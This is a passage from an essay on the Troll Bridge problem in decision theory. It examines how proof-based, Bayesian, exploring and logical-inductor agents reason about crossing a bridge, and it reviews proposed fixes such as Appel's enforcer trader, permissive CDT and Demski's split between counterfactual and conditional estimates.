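*Troll Bridge* concludes that all of its examples depend on a version of the chicken rule. The agent above has no such rule in its code, but step 5 shows that it follows one: if PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, PA also proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses. The conclusion is therefore right about this example if we count a rule that follows from the search order. Eisenstat's original agent follows the same kind of rule, since a proof that it doesn't take action 1 is enough to make it take action 1. The agent that checks staying first breaks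 the rule if PA is inconsistent, because it then stays. This exception allows it to get past the original troll.

The chicken rule protects an agent in five-and-ten because the spurious proof that taking the ten yields 0 conflicts with the natural proof that it yields 10. In Troll Bridge, no natural proof contradicts D. To prove that crossing yields 10, PA would have to prove that the agent crosses only if PA is consistent, but the agent's code makes it cross if PA is inconsistent.

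D also differs from the spurious proofs in five-and-ten because PA can't prove that the agent stays. PA does prove that the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent. The axioms of PA hold in some structures where a nonstandard number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The agent crosses in exactly those structures, and the troll blows up the bridge in all of them.

This also defeats a filter for spurious proofs that *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes. The filter accepts that an action leads to an outcome only if PA proves the conditional and does not prove that the agent avoids the action, so it rejects conditionals that PA can prove merely because it has ruled out the action. D passes this filter, however, so by this standard crossing leads to −10, staying leads to 0, and the agent chooses correctly. The post warns that the filter can accept conditionals that seem intuitively wrong.

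Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the problem of spurious proofs, which the rule was meant to solve. Demski notes that such proofs are much more common than situations like Troll Bridge, so an agent that gave up the rule to get past the troll would probably lose more than it gained.

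## Troll Bridge: agents that weigh probabilities and learn

Demski's *Troll Bridge* also has a version for an agent that uses probabilities, and that agent refuses to cross too. Refusing is easier to justify for the proof-based agent, which acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe. An agent with probabilities doesn't need a proof, so if it thinks its logic is very probably sound, it should be able to treat the troll as a small risk and cross.

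### The Bayesian version

This agent has a probability function P that respects logic, so P gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. The agent follows EDT, with two extra lines for cases where a conditional probability would be 0/0:

```
Agent:
    if P(Agent = cross) = 0:  return cross
    if P(Agent = stay) = 0:   return stay
    if E(payoff | Agent = cross) > E(payoff | Agent = stay):
        return cross
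    return stay

World:
    if Agent = cross:
        if P(Agent = cross) = 0:  return -10
        else:                     return 10
    return 0
```

The extra lines are a chicken rule that uses probability zero instead of a proof. This troll ignores whether PA is consistent and looks only at the agent's probabilities. It blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the top line, that is, because the agent was certain it would not cross.

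As with the original chicken rule, if PA is consistent, it can't prove that the agent stays. So if P gives positive probability to every sentence PA doesn't refute, the top line never triggers, and a program that always crosses gets 10.

Let D again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows, provided it can prove that P respects logic:

1. (World's code.) Staying yields 0.
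2. Suppose □D, and suppose that the agent crosses.
3. Since PA proves D, it refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10", and P gives that sentence probability 0. So unless P(cross) is zero, the expected payoff of crossing is exactly −10. The expected payoff of staying is 0.
4. (Agent's code.) The agent crosses only if P(cross) is zero or crossing has the higher expected payoff. Step 3 excludes the higher payoff, so P(cross) is zero.
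5. (World's code.) The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. This derives D from □D alone, so PA proves □D → D. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

P respects logic, so the agent is now certain that crossing would bring −10, and it stays.

The proof-based derivation had to reach a contradiction in PA before the troll would act, and its success depended on the agent's search order. Here the agent can check the two extra lines in either order. Demski also considers an agent that crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, and has the troll punish that too. This change seems unnecessary, because the expected payoffs are −10 and 0 once PA proves D.

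The exact meaning of "respects logic" matters only if PA is inconsistent. PA would then both prove and refute every sentence, so P couldn't assign 1 to everything proved and 0 to everything refuted. The derivation relies on P assigning 0 to whatever PA refutes. So P assigns probability 0 to crossing, the agent crosses because of the top line, and the troll strikes, as D states.

### How little the risk matters

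Suppose the explosion has a utility of only −0.000001, while a safe crossing still has a utility of 10. If an agent that weighs the risk gives probability q to the troll striking when it crosses, the expected utility of crossing is 10 × (1 − q) − 0.000001 × q. That is about 5 when q is 50%, and still about 0.001 when q is 99.99%, which is better than the 0 from staying. Crossing becomes the worse option only when q is above roughly 99.99999%.

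The agent in the derivation stays anyway. The proof relies only on an explosion being worse than staying, not on the size of the payoffs. PA now proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −0.000001", and the agent compares that number with 0 without ever considering the 10. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar troll, with a payoff of 1 for crossing safely and any negative number for the explosion, and concludes that the agent refuses to cross whatever its prior beliefs.

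The agent can refuse to cross even when it is very confident in its own logic. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the top line being triggered. It can prove that it crosses only in that case, so it assigns the same probability to crossing. The probability of an explosion, given that it crosses, is one in a million divided by one in a million, which is 1. If the agent becomes a thousand times more confident in its logic, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 1.

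The agent that always takes the left path makes a similar mistake when it judges the right-hand path by what happens after a cosmic ray damages its circuits. That agent starts out with a habit of going left, whereas the agent at the bridge has no habit of staying before it finds the proof. The proof works only because the agent would act on it.

### Agents that have not found every proof

A P that respects logic completely is logically omniscient, which no real agent is. One reader of *Troll Bridge* therefore expected an uncertain agent to cross, since it can act on a rule of thumb that gives it a 99% chance of a safe crossing, without a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski replied that an uncertain agent must still accept proofs, so once it finds a proof of D, it has to replace the 99% with 0.

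Another reader asked whether the proof of D still exists for such an agent. If □D means that PA proves D, step 4 fails, because the agent may not have found the proof yet and may cross for a good reason. If □D means that the agent's own limited search finds a proof, step 4 works, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover limited searches. Demski proposed using Critch's bounded version of the theorem. This requires extra assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed in general to find the right proof. So the refusal to cross follows rigorously for the omniscient agent, but for a limited agent it depends on details that the post leaves open.

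### From the chicken rule to exploration

Forced exploration solves the five-and-ten problem for a learning agent. In Troll Bridge, it would mean crossing now and then to learn whether the bridge is safe, but the troll punishes any crossing made for a reason other than that crossing is a good idea, including exploration.

Demski argues that exploration and the chicken rule are closely related anyway, and links them through a series of rules:

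- If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability 0, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
- With probability ε, take an action at random.

If P respects logic and gives positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute, an action has probability 0 exactly when PA refutes it, so a rule about proofs and a rule about probability 0 are equivalent. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε is also reasonable, because conditional estimates are undefined at probability 0 and unreliable just above it. Garrabrant's exploring agent in five-and-ten uses such a threshold. Demski and Garrabrant recommend this method of exploration because exploring teaches the agent something useful only if it can't predict when it is about to explore. Replacing the threshold with a random draw changes only the source of the unpredictability.

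The chicken rule and exploration also have matching purposes. The chicken rule stops PA from ruling out an action, so the agent can reason about taking it without contradiction. Exploration makes sure the agent has tried the action, so its estimates are based on some data.

In the next version of the puzzle, the agent plays many rounds. In, say, 2% of them, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In the rest, it behaves like the Bayesian agent, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll strikes if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

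Suppose PA proves that crossing in a given round yields −10, and the agent crosses in that round. Its estimates match what PA has proved, so crossing can't have looked better than staying. The agent must have been exploring or have given crossing probability 0, and it gives crossing probability 0 only if PA is inconsistent. The troll strikes in both cases. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing yields −10.

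The agent then crosses only when it explores. It loses 10 in one round in a hundred and gets 0 in the others, for an average of −0.1. If it also crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would average 9.7. Its experience can't correct the error, because every crossing it makes from then on ends in an explosion. Exploration misled the agent in Garrabrant's bonus game in a similar way.

### Learners without logic

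An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives. It doesn't search for proofs about itself, so it doesn't need a chicken rule, but it does have to explore. A troll can blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses in order to explore.

Suppose such a learner explores as often as the agent above and starts with an estimate of 5 for crossing and 0 for staying. It crosses in the first ordinary round and gets 10, which raises its estimate for crossing. An occasional explosion lowers the estimate a little, but unless several come very early, the learner keeps crossing, and its average reward per crossing settles at about 9.8. If its estimate for crossing starts at −1 instead, it crosses only when it explores. Each of those crossings brings −10 and lowers the estimate further, so the learner never learns that an ordinary crossing is safe.

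This result is unfortunate for the pessimistic learner, but Demski doesn't count it as a genuine Troll Bridge. Demski's 2021 essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sets two conditions. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross if it tried. The reinforcement learner doesn't meet the first condition, because an optimistic one crosses. A Bayesian agent that refused to cross only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent wouldn't meet it either, and its caution wouldn't seem strange.

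A harsher troll could also blow up the bridge when the learner crosses without a record of successful crossings. No learner could then succeed, since it would need that record before its first safe crossing. This case meets the first test but not the second, because the learner has no way to cross safely and is right to avoid the bridge. The Bayesian agent meets both tests. It refuses to cross under any prior, even though the bridge would hold if it crossed because of its expected payoff.

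By these tests, Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that reason logically, which may include some reinforcement learners. In the comments on the 2021 essay, Demski expects a highly capable learner to do something like logical reasoning internally, even if its training algorithm does not refer to proofs. Training might remove the patterns of thought that fail at the bridge. The learner would then cross, but its designers would not learn which step in the reasoning was wrong.

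### A logical inductor at the bridge

A logical inductor learns from both experience and proofs. *Troll Bridge* reports that an exploring agent built on one may cross successfully for a long time, earning +10 a round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. The post omits the argument for this result, describing it as more complicated than the Bayesian one.

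Demski had already sketched a derivation for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017). In round n, this agent decides in two stages. It first uses the logical inductor's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. The policy then reads the prices of day n and picks an action. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent is exploring. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 5 for staying and 0 if the bridge explodes.

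1. Suppose that by day f(n) the theorem-prover has proved "if the agent crosses in round n, it gets 0", and that the agent crosses.
2. Either the agent was exploring, or its chosen policy told it to cross.
3. If n is large enough, the prices of day f(n) roughly agree with what the theorem-prover has proved, so the best policy by those prices is to stay.
4. The agent was therefore exploring, and it gets 0.
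5. By Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that crossing yields 0 in every round from some point on.

This is consistent with a long run of successful crossings, because the proof covers only the later rounds. Choosing the policy from earlier prices delays the refusal but doesn't prevent it, as long as f grows without bound. For example, if f(n) is the number of digits in n and the prices first reflect the proof on day 20, the agent stops crossing at about round 10¹⁹.

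Demski attributed the main ideas to Eisenstat and had not checked the sketch in detail. The sketch's weak point is step 3, which requires the prices to be right on the day the agent chooses, not just in the limit.

Christiano objected on these grounds in the comments. He suggested considering a trader that has 90% of the initial money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty as soon as the theorem-prover proves something, a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt that trader at once. If prices only move quickly towards certainty, the trader might stay solvent long enough to block the proof. Demski expected the result to be much the same but agreed that someone should check.

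### The enforcer

Appel's 2018 post *Passing Troll Bridge* addresses Christiano's question. In the same post, Appel identifies the budget loophole in Garrabrant's five-and-ten construction. Appel uses payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, and the troll again blows up the bridge only when the agent explores.

Appel concludes that the agent probably ends up refusing to cross if its inductor's prices jump to certainty when a sentence is proved. The standard inductor may also fail, because the loophole lets traders bet without limit on a proved sentence. If a proof appeared that crossing yields 0, some small trader could bet enough on it to outweigh all the other traders. The agent would then cross only to explore, and crossing would in fact yield 0. Löb's theorem needs this implication, from the proof to the outcome, as its premise.

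Appel closes the loophole by limiting the size of each trade. A trader may trade at most one share for each dollar it would have left if all its open bets went as badly as possible. For example, a trader that started with $10 and could lose up to $4 on its open bets may trade at most six shares at a time, even in a sentence the theorem-prover has settled.

The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because prices of settled sentences may approach a dollar too slowly, and a trader whose bets grow fast enough could exploit the gap. But Appel argues that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds, because the traders in the proofs either don't need such large bets or can be changed slightly so that they don't.

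Appel adds a wealthy trader, the enforcer, to this market to bet that crossing will turn out well. The enforcer buys contracts on the payoff of crossing, which are cancelled if the agent stays. It starts buying when the price drops below 51 cents, buys more as the price falls, and has committed its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. So as long as the other traders can't exhaust that budget, the expected payoff of crossing stays above 0.505.

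The threshold is 0.505 because staying always yields 0.5, and after some day the market's estimate of that payoff remains within 0.005 of the true value. The enforcer waits until then to start trading. From then on, the estimate for staying is below 0.505 and the estimate for crossing is above it, so the agent crosses.

The other traders can push the estimate down only by selling contracts to the enforcer, and they usually lose money doing so. Suppose one crossing in a hundred is an exploration step. A contract that the enforcer buys for 51 cents pays a dollar the other 99 times, so the enforcer makes 48 cents on average. However, a run of early explosions could drain the enforcer's budget before the profits arrive.

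Appel rules this out by analogy with gambler's ruin, the result that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke. The argument needs the stronger claim that a gambler in a losing game almost never catches up with an opponent who starts much richer. Appel is extremely confident of that claim but does not prove it.

The argument also needs the theorem-prover to report results without a bias towards explosions. If it reported explosions promptly but successful crossings only after long delays, the enforcer would take its losses promptly but wait a long time for its winnings. Letting the agent observe each payoff immediately would avoid this. Given both assumptions, a large enough starting budget brings the probability that the agent crosses for ever, apart from exploration, as close to 1 as desired.

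The proof of disaster no longer exists, so it doesn't interfere. If the theorem-prover did prove that crossing yields 0, the enforcer could outbid the traders who believed it, and the agent might still cross safely. PA therefore can't prove that a proof of disaster would lead to disaster, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Appel calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects the right solution to get rid of exploration altogether. The construction's designer has to know beforehand that crossing is good and give the money to a trader that bets on it. Under the two assumptions, the construction answers Christiano's question by showing that a rich trader can get the agent across, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to cross from an arbitrary starting point.

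### Two repairs that work against each other

The enforcer is the rich trader from the five-and-ten problem with a better opinion to defend. One holds up a true estimate for crossing, the other holds down a true estimate for the ten, and both depend on having more money than everyone who disagrees. The limit on trades that protects the enforcer from a proof should protect the other trader too. The same change to the market therefore has opposite effects on the two puzzles:

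| How prices respond to a proof | Five-and-ten, without exploration | Troll Bridge, with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| They jump to certainty | The agent takes the ten if the natural proof arrives in time | The agent probably refuses to cross |
| Traders may bet without limit on what is proved | The result may depend on the order of the proofs | The agent can end up refusing |
| A limit on trades lets a rich trader resist | A rich trader can probably keep the agent on the five | A rich trader can probably get the agent across |

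In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds loosening the connection between an agent's beliefs and logic an interesting but worryingly unprincipled way to get past the troll. Traders can make a risk-free profit when a market underprices a proved sentence, and every principle of good belief favours correcting the price. At the bridge, however, the correction makes the agent's decisions much worse.

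Exploration has the same double effect. It bankrupts the trader that keeps the agent away from the ten dollars, but at the bridge it leads to crossings that the troll punishes. The derivation for the exploring agent needs both respect for logic and exploration. If the agent has a proof that crossing leads to disaster, respect for logic ensures that it never crosses on the grounds that crossing looks good, and exploration ensures that it sometimes crosses anyway and gets blown up.

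## Whether refusing to cross is a mistake, and proposed ways across

The proof that crossing ends badly looks valid, and most participants in the debate accept it. People disagree about whether its conclusion D, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", also answers the question the agent has to settle, which is what would happen if it crossed.

### The queen sacrifice

A reader of *Troll Bridge* restated the proof-based agent's reasoning so that it sounds sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

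Demski answered with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by first moving the queen into danger. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. The player concludes that the move is bad because they would probably miss the checkmate after making it. Demski argued that the player should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish. Otherwise, the player can avoid a good move because it looks foolish, when it looks foolish only because the player avoids it.

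The reader replied that such reasoning is often right. A weak player who suspects a checkmate is available should remember that queen sacrifices usually fail. Skill also varies from day to day, so a player whose last few moves were poor should avoid plans that need precise play. The reader then imagined a player whose moves are chosen by a vote among several habits. One habit plays good chess and rates a risky plan at 80% and a quiet move at 75%, provided it also chooses the later moves. Another favors moving big pieces and would ruin the risky plan. The winning move is then evidence about which habit controls the play, and the player should take that into account.

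In response, Demski agreed that expecting poor play after a foolish-looking move makes perfect sense, and that the agent at the bridge makes sense too if it reasons the same way. He still objected to this reasoning when the move looks foolish *only* because poor play is expected to follow it. He could see himself accepting the proof-based agent's reasoning by this standard, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe and would never take the risk unless something had gone wrong. But he considered the Bayesian agent's reasoning "completely wrong".

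This seems to me the right distinction. Before the Bayesian agent finds the proof, its only reason not to cross is a small risk, which it could accept. The proof adds only that an agent that accepted it would have no good reason to cross, and gives no new information about the troll or the bridge.

### Being right about one's own code

Another reader defended the agent with an odd example. If an agent that reasons in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, it would have to conclude that PA is inconsistent. We would say nobody could ever see this, but the agent can't rule it out on the ground that PA is consistent, because it can't prove that. In the same way, if the agent's source code implies that it won't cross and it then crosses, it has made PA inconsistent.

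Demski pointed out that PA proves that the ball won't both stop and not stop. An agent using PA is therefore certain that the world contains no contradictions, even though it can't prove that PA is consistent. The ball example conflates these two claims.

The reader had a better argument, which doesn't need the ball. We can study the agent's code from outside, and we will also conclude that if an agent with this code crosses, PA is inconsistent. So the agent is right about the kind of agent it is. An agent built to act only once it was certain that its logic was consistent would never do anything, because that certainty doesn't exist, but it wouldn't be making a mistake.

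I find this convincing for the proof-based agent, which stays put because its designer asked for certainty. The Bayesian agent's designer wanted it to weigh a small chance of an explosion against a large chance of a safe crossing, yet it refuses to cross even when the explosion would do almost no harm. Being right about agents with its code doesn't excuse the refusal, because the designer meant that code to produce a different decision.

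### What an onlooker may infer

A third reader suggested that the agent makes an inference that only an onlooker should make. An onlooker who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that the agent's reasoning has broken down, and should expect an explosion. The agent is still deciding, so it should consider only what crossing would cause, not what it would reveal about the agent's logic. The reader added that the consistency of the logic controls what the agent does, not the other way round.

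Demski agreed with all of this, but the agent still needs a rule for which inferences to ignore. Another reader tested the idea on a bridge that is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. This is also an inference from the action back to its cause, and here it gives the right answer. A reply noted that the agent doesn't need this inference, because Löb's theorem proves the bridge safe without mentioning the agent.

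The reader then proposed a bridge that is safe exactly when the agent would decide to cross. The reply was that this description is too weak to act on. If the bridge is unsafe and the agent is going to stay, the description is true, but staying is still correct.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is harder for the onlooker view, since an agent that ignores what its choice reveals about the copy will defect and do worse. So the agent has to keep the onlooker's inference about its copy but drop the one about its logic, and nobody in the exchange said how to distinguish them.

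### The smoking lesion

Philosophers have long used a similar case against evidential decision theory (EDT). In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. An EDT agent that would enjoy smoking refuses, because its chance of cancer is higher given that it smokes. Most people find this silly, since refusing doesn't remove the lesion.

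*Troll Bridge* matches inconsistent logic to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. In both problems, a hidden fault would both push the agent towards an action and harm the agent, so the agent avoids the action as if that could remove the fault. Proof-based agents and EDT agents fail in the same way because both evaluate an action as they would an observation, by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

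Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he was never satisfied with how the original is set up. It is hard to describe a situation in which an EDT agent would face the original problem. The statistics come from people who smoke because they crave it, so they may not apply to an agent that decides by calculating expected utility. At the bridge, the agent derives the connection between crossing and disaster from its own code, not from statistics about other agents. Demski has defended EDT at length against objections like the smoking lesion and the queen sacrifice, but he says those defences don't work here.

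### When the troll leaves no way across

In the story, the troll strikes when the agent crosses for a bad reason, and one reader asked what "bad" means. Suppose it means crossing despite a proof of D, the statement that crossing ends in disaster. The reader argued that no sensible agent could then cross, whatever method it used to evaluate actions. If PA proves D and the agent crosses anyway, it has crossed for a bad reason, so the troll strikes and D is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

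In this version, the bridge explodes even for a program that always crosses and never reasons about anything. The original troll lets that program pass if PA is consistent, and it gets 10. For this program, D just states that the bridge explodes, and under the new rule the bridge explodes exactly when PA proves D. D is therefore true exactly when it is provable, like the sentence "this sentence is provable". PA proves both, so the bridge explodes.

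Demski replied that the meaning of "bad" should depend on the agent. The troll is a way of criticising a particular decision theory, so the bad reason should be one that the theory's supporters would recognise as bad. For someone who thinks agents should act on PA proofs, the inconsistency of PA is a natural choice. The reader's definition assumes that a good agent never acts against a proof of harm, which is the point in dispute.

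Some supporters of proof-based agents think even the original troll is unfair. They told Demski that it is perfectly reasonable for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent. Demski regards this as the main disagreement. If that belief is reasonable, Troll Bridge is almost no evidence against proof-based decision theory. The reader's troll is unfair because no program gets past it, but the original troll and the one in the Bayesian version both let some programs cross.

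### Beliefs that follow logic less closely

Every proposed way across has to block the inference from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "the agent won't cross for a good reason". Without that inference, Löb's theorem can't be applied.

The most direct way to get the agent to cross is to let it doubt what it has proved. Appel's modified logical inductor does this by limiting the size of trades. The drawback is that the market can then price a proved sentence too low, which no principle of good belief supports.

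A reader of *Troll Bridge* preferred to keep the beliefs strict and have the agent stop thinking early. The agent would reason that it is generally sensible and that the troll punishes only bad reasons, conclude that it will probably be fine, and cross without thinking further. To do this reliably, it could regularly consider a special action, "stop thinking about this". If it came across a harmful proof, it could also return to an earlier state of belief and avoid that line of thought from then on.

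Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still poor, and might wrongly decide that a useful line of thought was harmful and never find out. Going back to an earlier state can also fail. Suppose a powerful being rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that this is happening. An agent that realises it and then erases the discovery will act as usual and be punished, because it no longer knows which action earns the reward. Demski thinks the proposal depends on choosing correctly which thoughts to ignore, which is itself an unsolved problem.

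### Counterfactuals that ignore proofs

The agent could also believe everything it has proved but choose using a separate estimate of what each action would cause. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for this approach, which is causal decision theory in the broad sense. If the agent's counterfactual estimate for crossing can stay at 10 after PA has proved D, the agent can cross because crossing looks good, and the derivation stops.

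For a long time Demski was unimpressed, because he wanted to know which counterfactuals were correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he describes coming round to Eisenstat's view that this was the wrong question to ask first. The rules of probability only exclude certain combinations of beliefs, such as 70% for rain and 70% for no rain, and leave open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise consist of the few rules that any reasonable set of estimates must obey, and leave most estimates up to the agent.

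The loosest such theory is what Demski calls permissive CDT. Its one basic rule is that if the agent believes an action would have a certain result and takes that action, it must either get that result or admit that it was wrong. The theory has no chicken rule and no forced exploration, so the agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up by experimenting.

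Permissive CDT gets the agent across the bridge, but an agent using it has trouble learning. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, the small box always holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. An agent that thinks in terms of physical causes believes the money is already there or not, so taking both boxes always brings $1 more. Under a rival hypothesis, taking only the big box brings $10 and taking both brings $1.

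Suppose the agent takes one box as an experiment and gets $10. The rival hypothesis was right, but the agent now concludes that the $10 was there all along and that taking both boxes would have brought $11. Nothing ever tests this, because the agent didn't take both. A trader who had bet on $1 for taking both boxes probably loses the money for good. If the trader had used ordinary conditional bets, the market would have refunded the money.

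So the agent can keep taking one box, receive $10 every time, and still believe that it could have had $11. Demski tried but failed to show that traders with the physical view would eventually lose. A commenter thought that the prices of the untested bets might move the other way, and Demski said he would be glad to be wrong. Eisenstat at one time defended the agent's belief on the grounds that the predictor might reward taking one box only when the agent does it as an experiment, in which case no experiment could show what happens when it isn't experimenting.

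Demski contrasts permissive CDT with what he calls the inferential theory, the idea behind EDT, which treats supposing an action as the same as learning that one has taken it. The inferential theory does well in the repeated Newcomb's problem but nearly always fails at the bridge. If an agent knows that crossing leads to disaster and then adds "I cross" to its knowledge, it can conclude by modus ponens that disaster will follow.

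### A bet against causal estimates

Demski rejects permissive CDT mainly because a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones. He gives a simple version of this argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, using the Death in Damascus story. A man can stay in Damascus or run to another city. Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses.

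A CDT agent in this position treats Death's location as fixed. It is equally likely to stay or run, so it gives itself a 50% chance of escaping. An EDT agent gives itself no chance, since Death will have foreseen either choice. The bookmaker makes the CDT agent two offers:

1. While it is choosing, the agent can pay 1 for a ticket that pays 3 if it escapes. At a 50% chance, the ticket looks worth 1.5, so the agent buys it.
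2. Just after it has acted, and before it sees anything new, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it escapes. The agent now treats its action as a fact that Death foresaw. It sees no chance of escape and takes the money.

| | If the agent dies | If the agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket | −1 | +2 |
| Making the promise | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

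The agent loses half a unit whatever happens. It learned nothing between the two bets and could foresee the second. It still buys the ticket because the bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not the agent buys it.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument. In one scenario, a CDT agent makes a single choice and loses money on average. A second scenario extends this to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

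One reply to Demski was that the bets might change the decision. In the earlier example, the agent always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a ray subtracts another 1,000. The causal estimate for going right is −10 and the conditional estimate is −1,010, because the agent goes right only after a ray has hit it. To exploit the gap, a bookmaker could charge 1 for a ticket that pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed. But the ticket makes going right the best choice, so going right is no longer a sign of a ray and the two estimates agree.

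Demski's answer was to make the bets tiny and reverse their order. Suppose a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the agent. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket worth about two millionths, which pays 2 if the agent goes right after a ray hits it. While choosing, the agent supposes that it goes left, sees no way for the ticket to pay out, and sells it back for a tenth of a millionth. It is certain to lose nine tenths of a millionth, and the bets are too small to affect which way it goes. In Demski's later, more careful version of the argument, the agent also buys first and sells back while it decides.

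The loss depends on how likely the action is, and can be almost nothing for very unlikely actions. The argument doesn't apply to an action with probability zero, so an agent that knows it won't take both boxes can hold any belief about taking both.

Another objection is that betting arguments imagine a bookmaker who stands outside the situation, offers bets without disturbing anything, and settles them at the end. The agents in these puzzles are part of the world they reason about, and so is anyone who bets with them. A commenter on Demski's essay therefore did not find the argument against CDT decisive. Demski called this a sensible position and compared it to Garrabrant's view that probability isn't the right tool for thinking about the consequences of one's own actions. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches learning theory for such agents, asked more generally why an agent should care about trades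 that nobody in its environment can make. Demski granted that this is a weakness of betting arguments, but he relies on them partly because the rules they support have turned out to be attractive for other reasons.

I think the objection weakens the argument, but the problem the argument identifies remains. An agent that keeps receiving $10 and believing it could have had $11 is mistaken, whether or not a bookmaker exposes the error. If it acts on that belief, it takes both boxes and gets $1.

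### Estimates that differ only in a hypothetical

Demski's own proposal keeps a separate counterfactual estimate but requires it to match the conditional one in practice. The two may differ only within a supposition that never comes true, and allowing that difference is enough to let the agent cross the bridge.

Suppose both estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. No bookmaker can exploit the agent, because the estimates agree. Now run the Löbian argument:

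1. Suppose PA proves D. The conditional estimate for crossing falls to −10.
2. The counterfactual estimate doesn't have to follow, and it stays at 10.
3. The agent chooses by the counterfactual estimate, so it crosses because crossing looks good.
4. The troll has no bad reason to punish, and the agent gets 10.

A proof of D therefore wouldn't make D true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If PA is sound, it has no proof of D, so the conditional estimate can also stay at 10. The disagreement in steps 1 and 2 exists only under the supposition.

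One could build a troll that strikes whenever the two estimates disagree. Demski replies that such a troll punishes every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross anyway. No agent could then get across, so refusing to cross would be reasonable.

In step 2, the agent has proof that crossing brings −10 but still expects 10. One reader worried that an agent that ignores such clear evidence might go wrong elsewhere. Demski accepted this as "precisely the sacrifice" he was making, and argued that any solution needs something like it. In his view, the estimate conflicts with logic but not with experience, because an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good reason to expect another safe crossing. If the design works, the agent will never encounter the proof.

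The example assumes that the two estimates agree. A full theory has to explain why they would, and Demski hopes that the agent would learn to make them agree. If an action's counterfactual estimate keeps differing from its conditional one, the agent has a reason to try the action and see which is right. A patient agent that doesn't fear an irreversible disaster would keep testing until the two agreed. This could replace forced exploration, but in the repeated Newcomb's problem, permissive CDT doesn't learn this way. It needs further rules that make the estimates converge without letting a proof of D lower the counterfactual one.

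Demski also sketched a version that uses a new kind of conditional contract, one that traders can't split into ordinary shares. In a logical inductor's market, a conditional contract on crossing is normally a combination of such shares. Once PA proves D, a share in "the agent crosses and gets 10" is worthless, and the conditional estimate falls with it. Someone who sold the new contract because of the proof would profit only if the agent actually crossed and the bridge exploded, so the proof alone wouldn't move the price.

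This gives up the usual formula for conditional probability. Some philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because of the 0/0 case, but as far as Demski knows they keep it wherever the division works, and he would drop it there too. He admits that the contract "sounds like a huge hack" and expects that this version would still need the chicken rule.

The most persistent critic in the comments argued that using a separate system, X, for counterfactuals only moves the problem to X. X must draw some conclusions from a supposition, or it would be useless for planning. If it reasons at all like PA, a troll can strike whenever X is inconsistent, and the original proof works with X in place of PA.

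Demski replied that X can be too weak to carry out the proof. But he agreed the concern is serious, because a learning system might come to rely on something like PA even if it didn't at first. His agent could still refuse to cross if the money was divided wrongly among its traders at the start. The critic asked why anyone should expect a well-designed learner to cross when nobody can name a wrong step in the proof. Demski said he was only trying to allow for rational agents that cross, not to show that refusing is irrational.

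That result is more modest than it first appears, but it meets the standard he had set. He had objected to an agent that refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs, and under his proposal, whether the agent crosses would depend on those beliefs.

### Agents that may not face the problem

Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result over such a set. Under suitable conditions, the agent learns to do at least as well as any true hypothesis guarantees.

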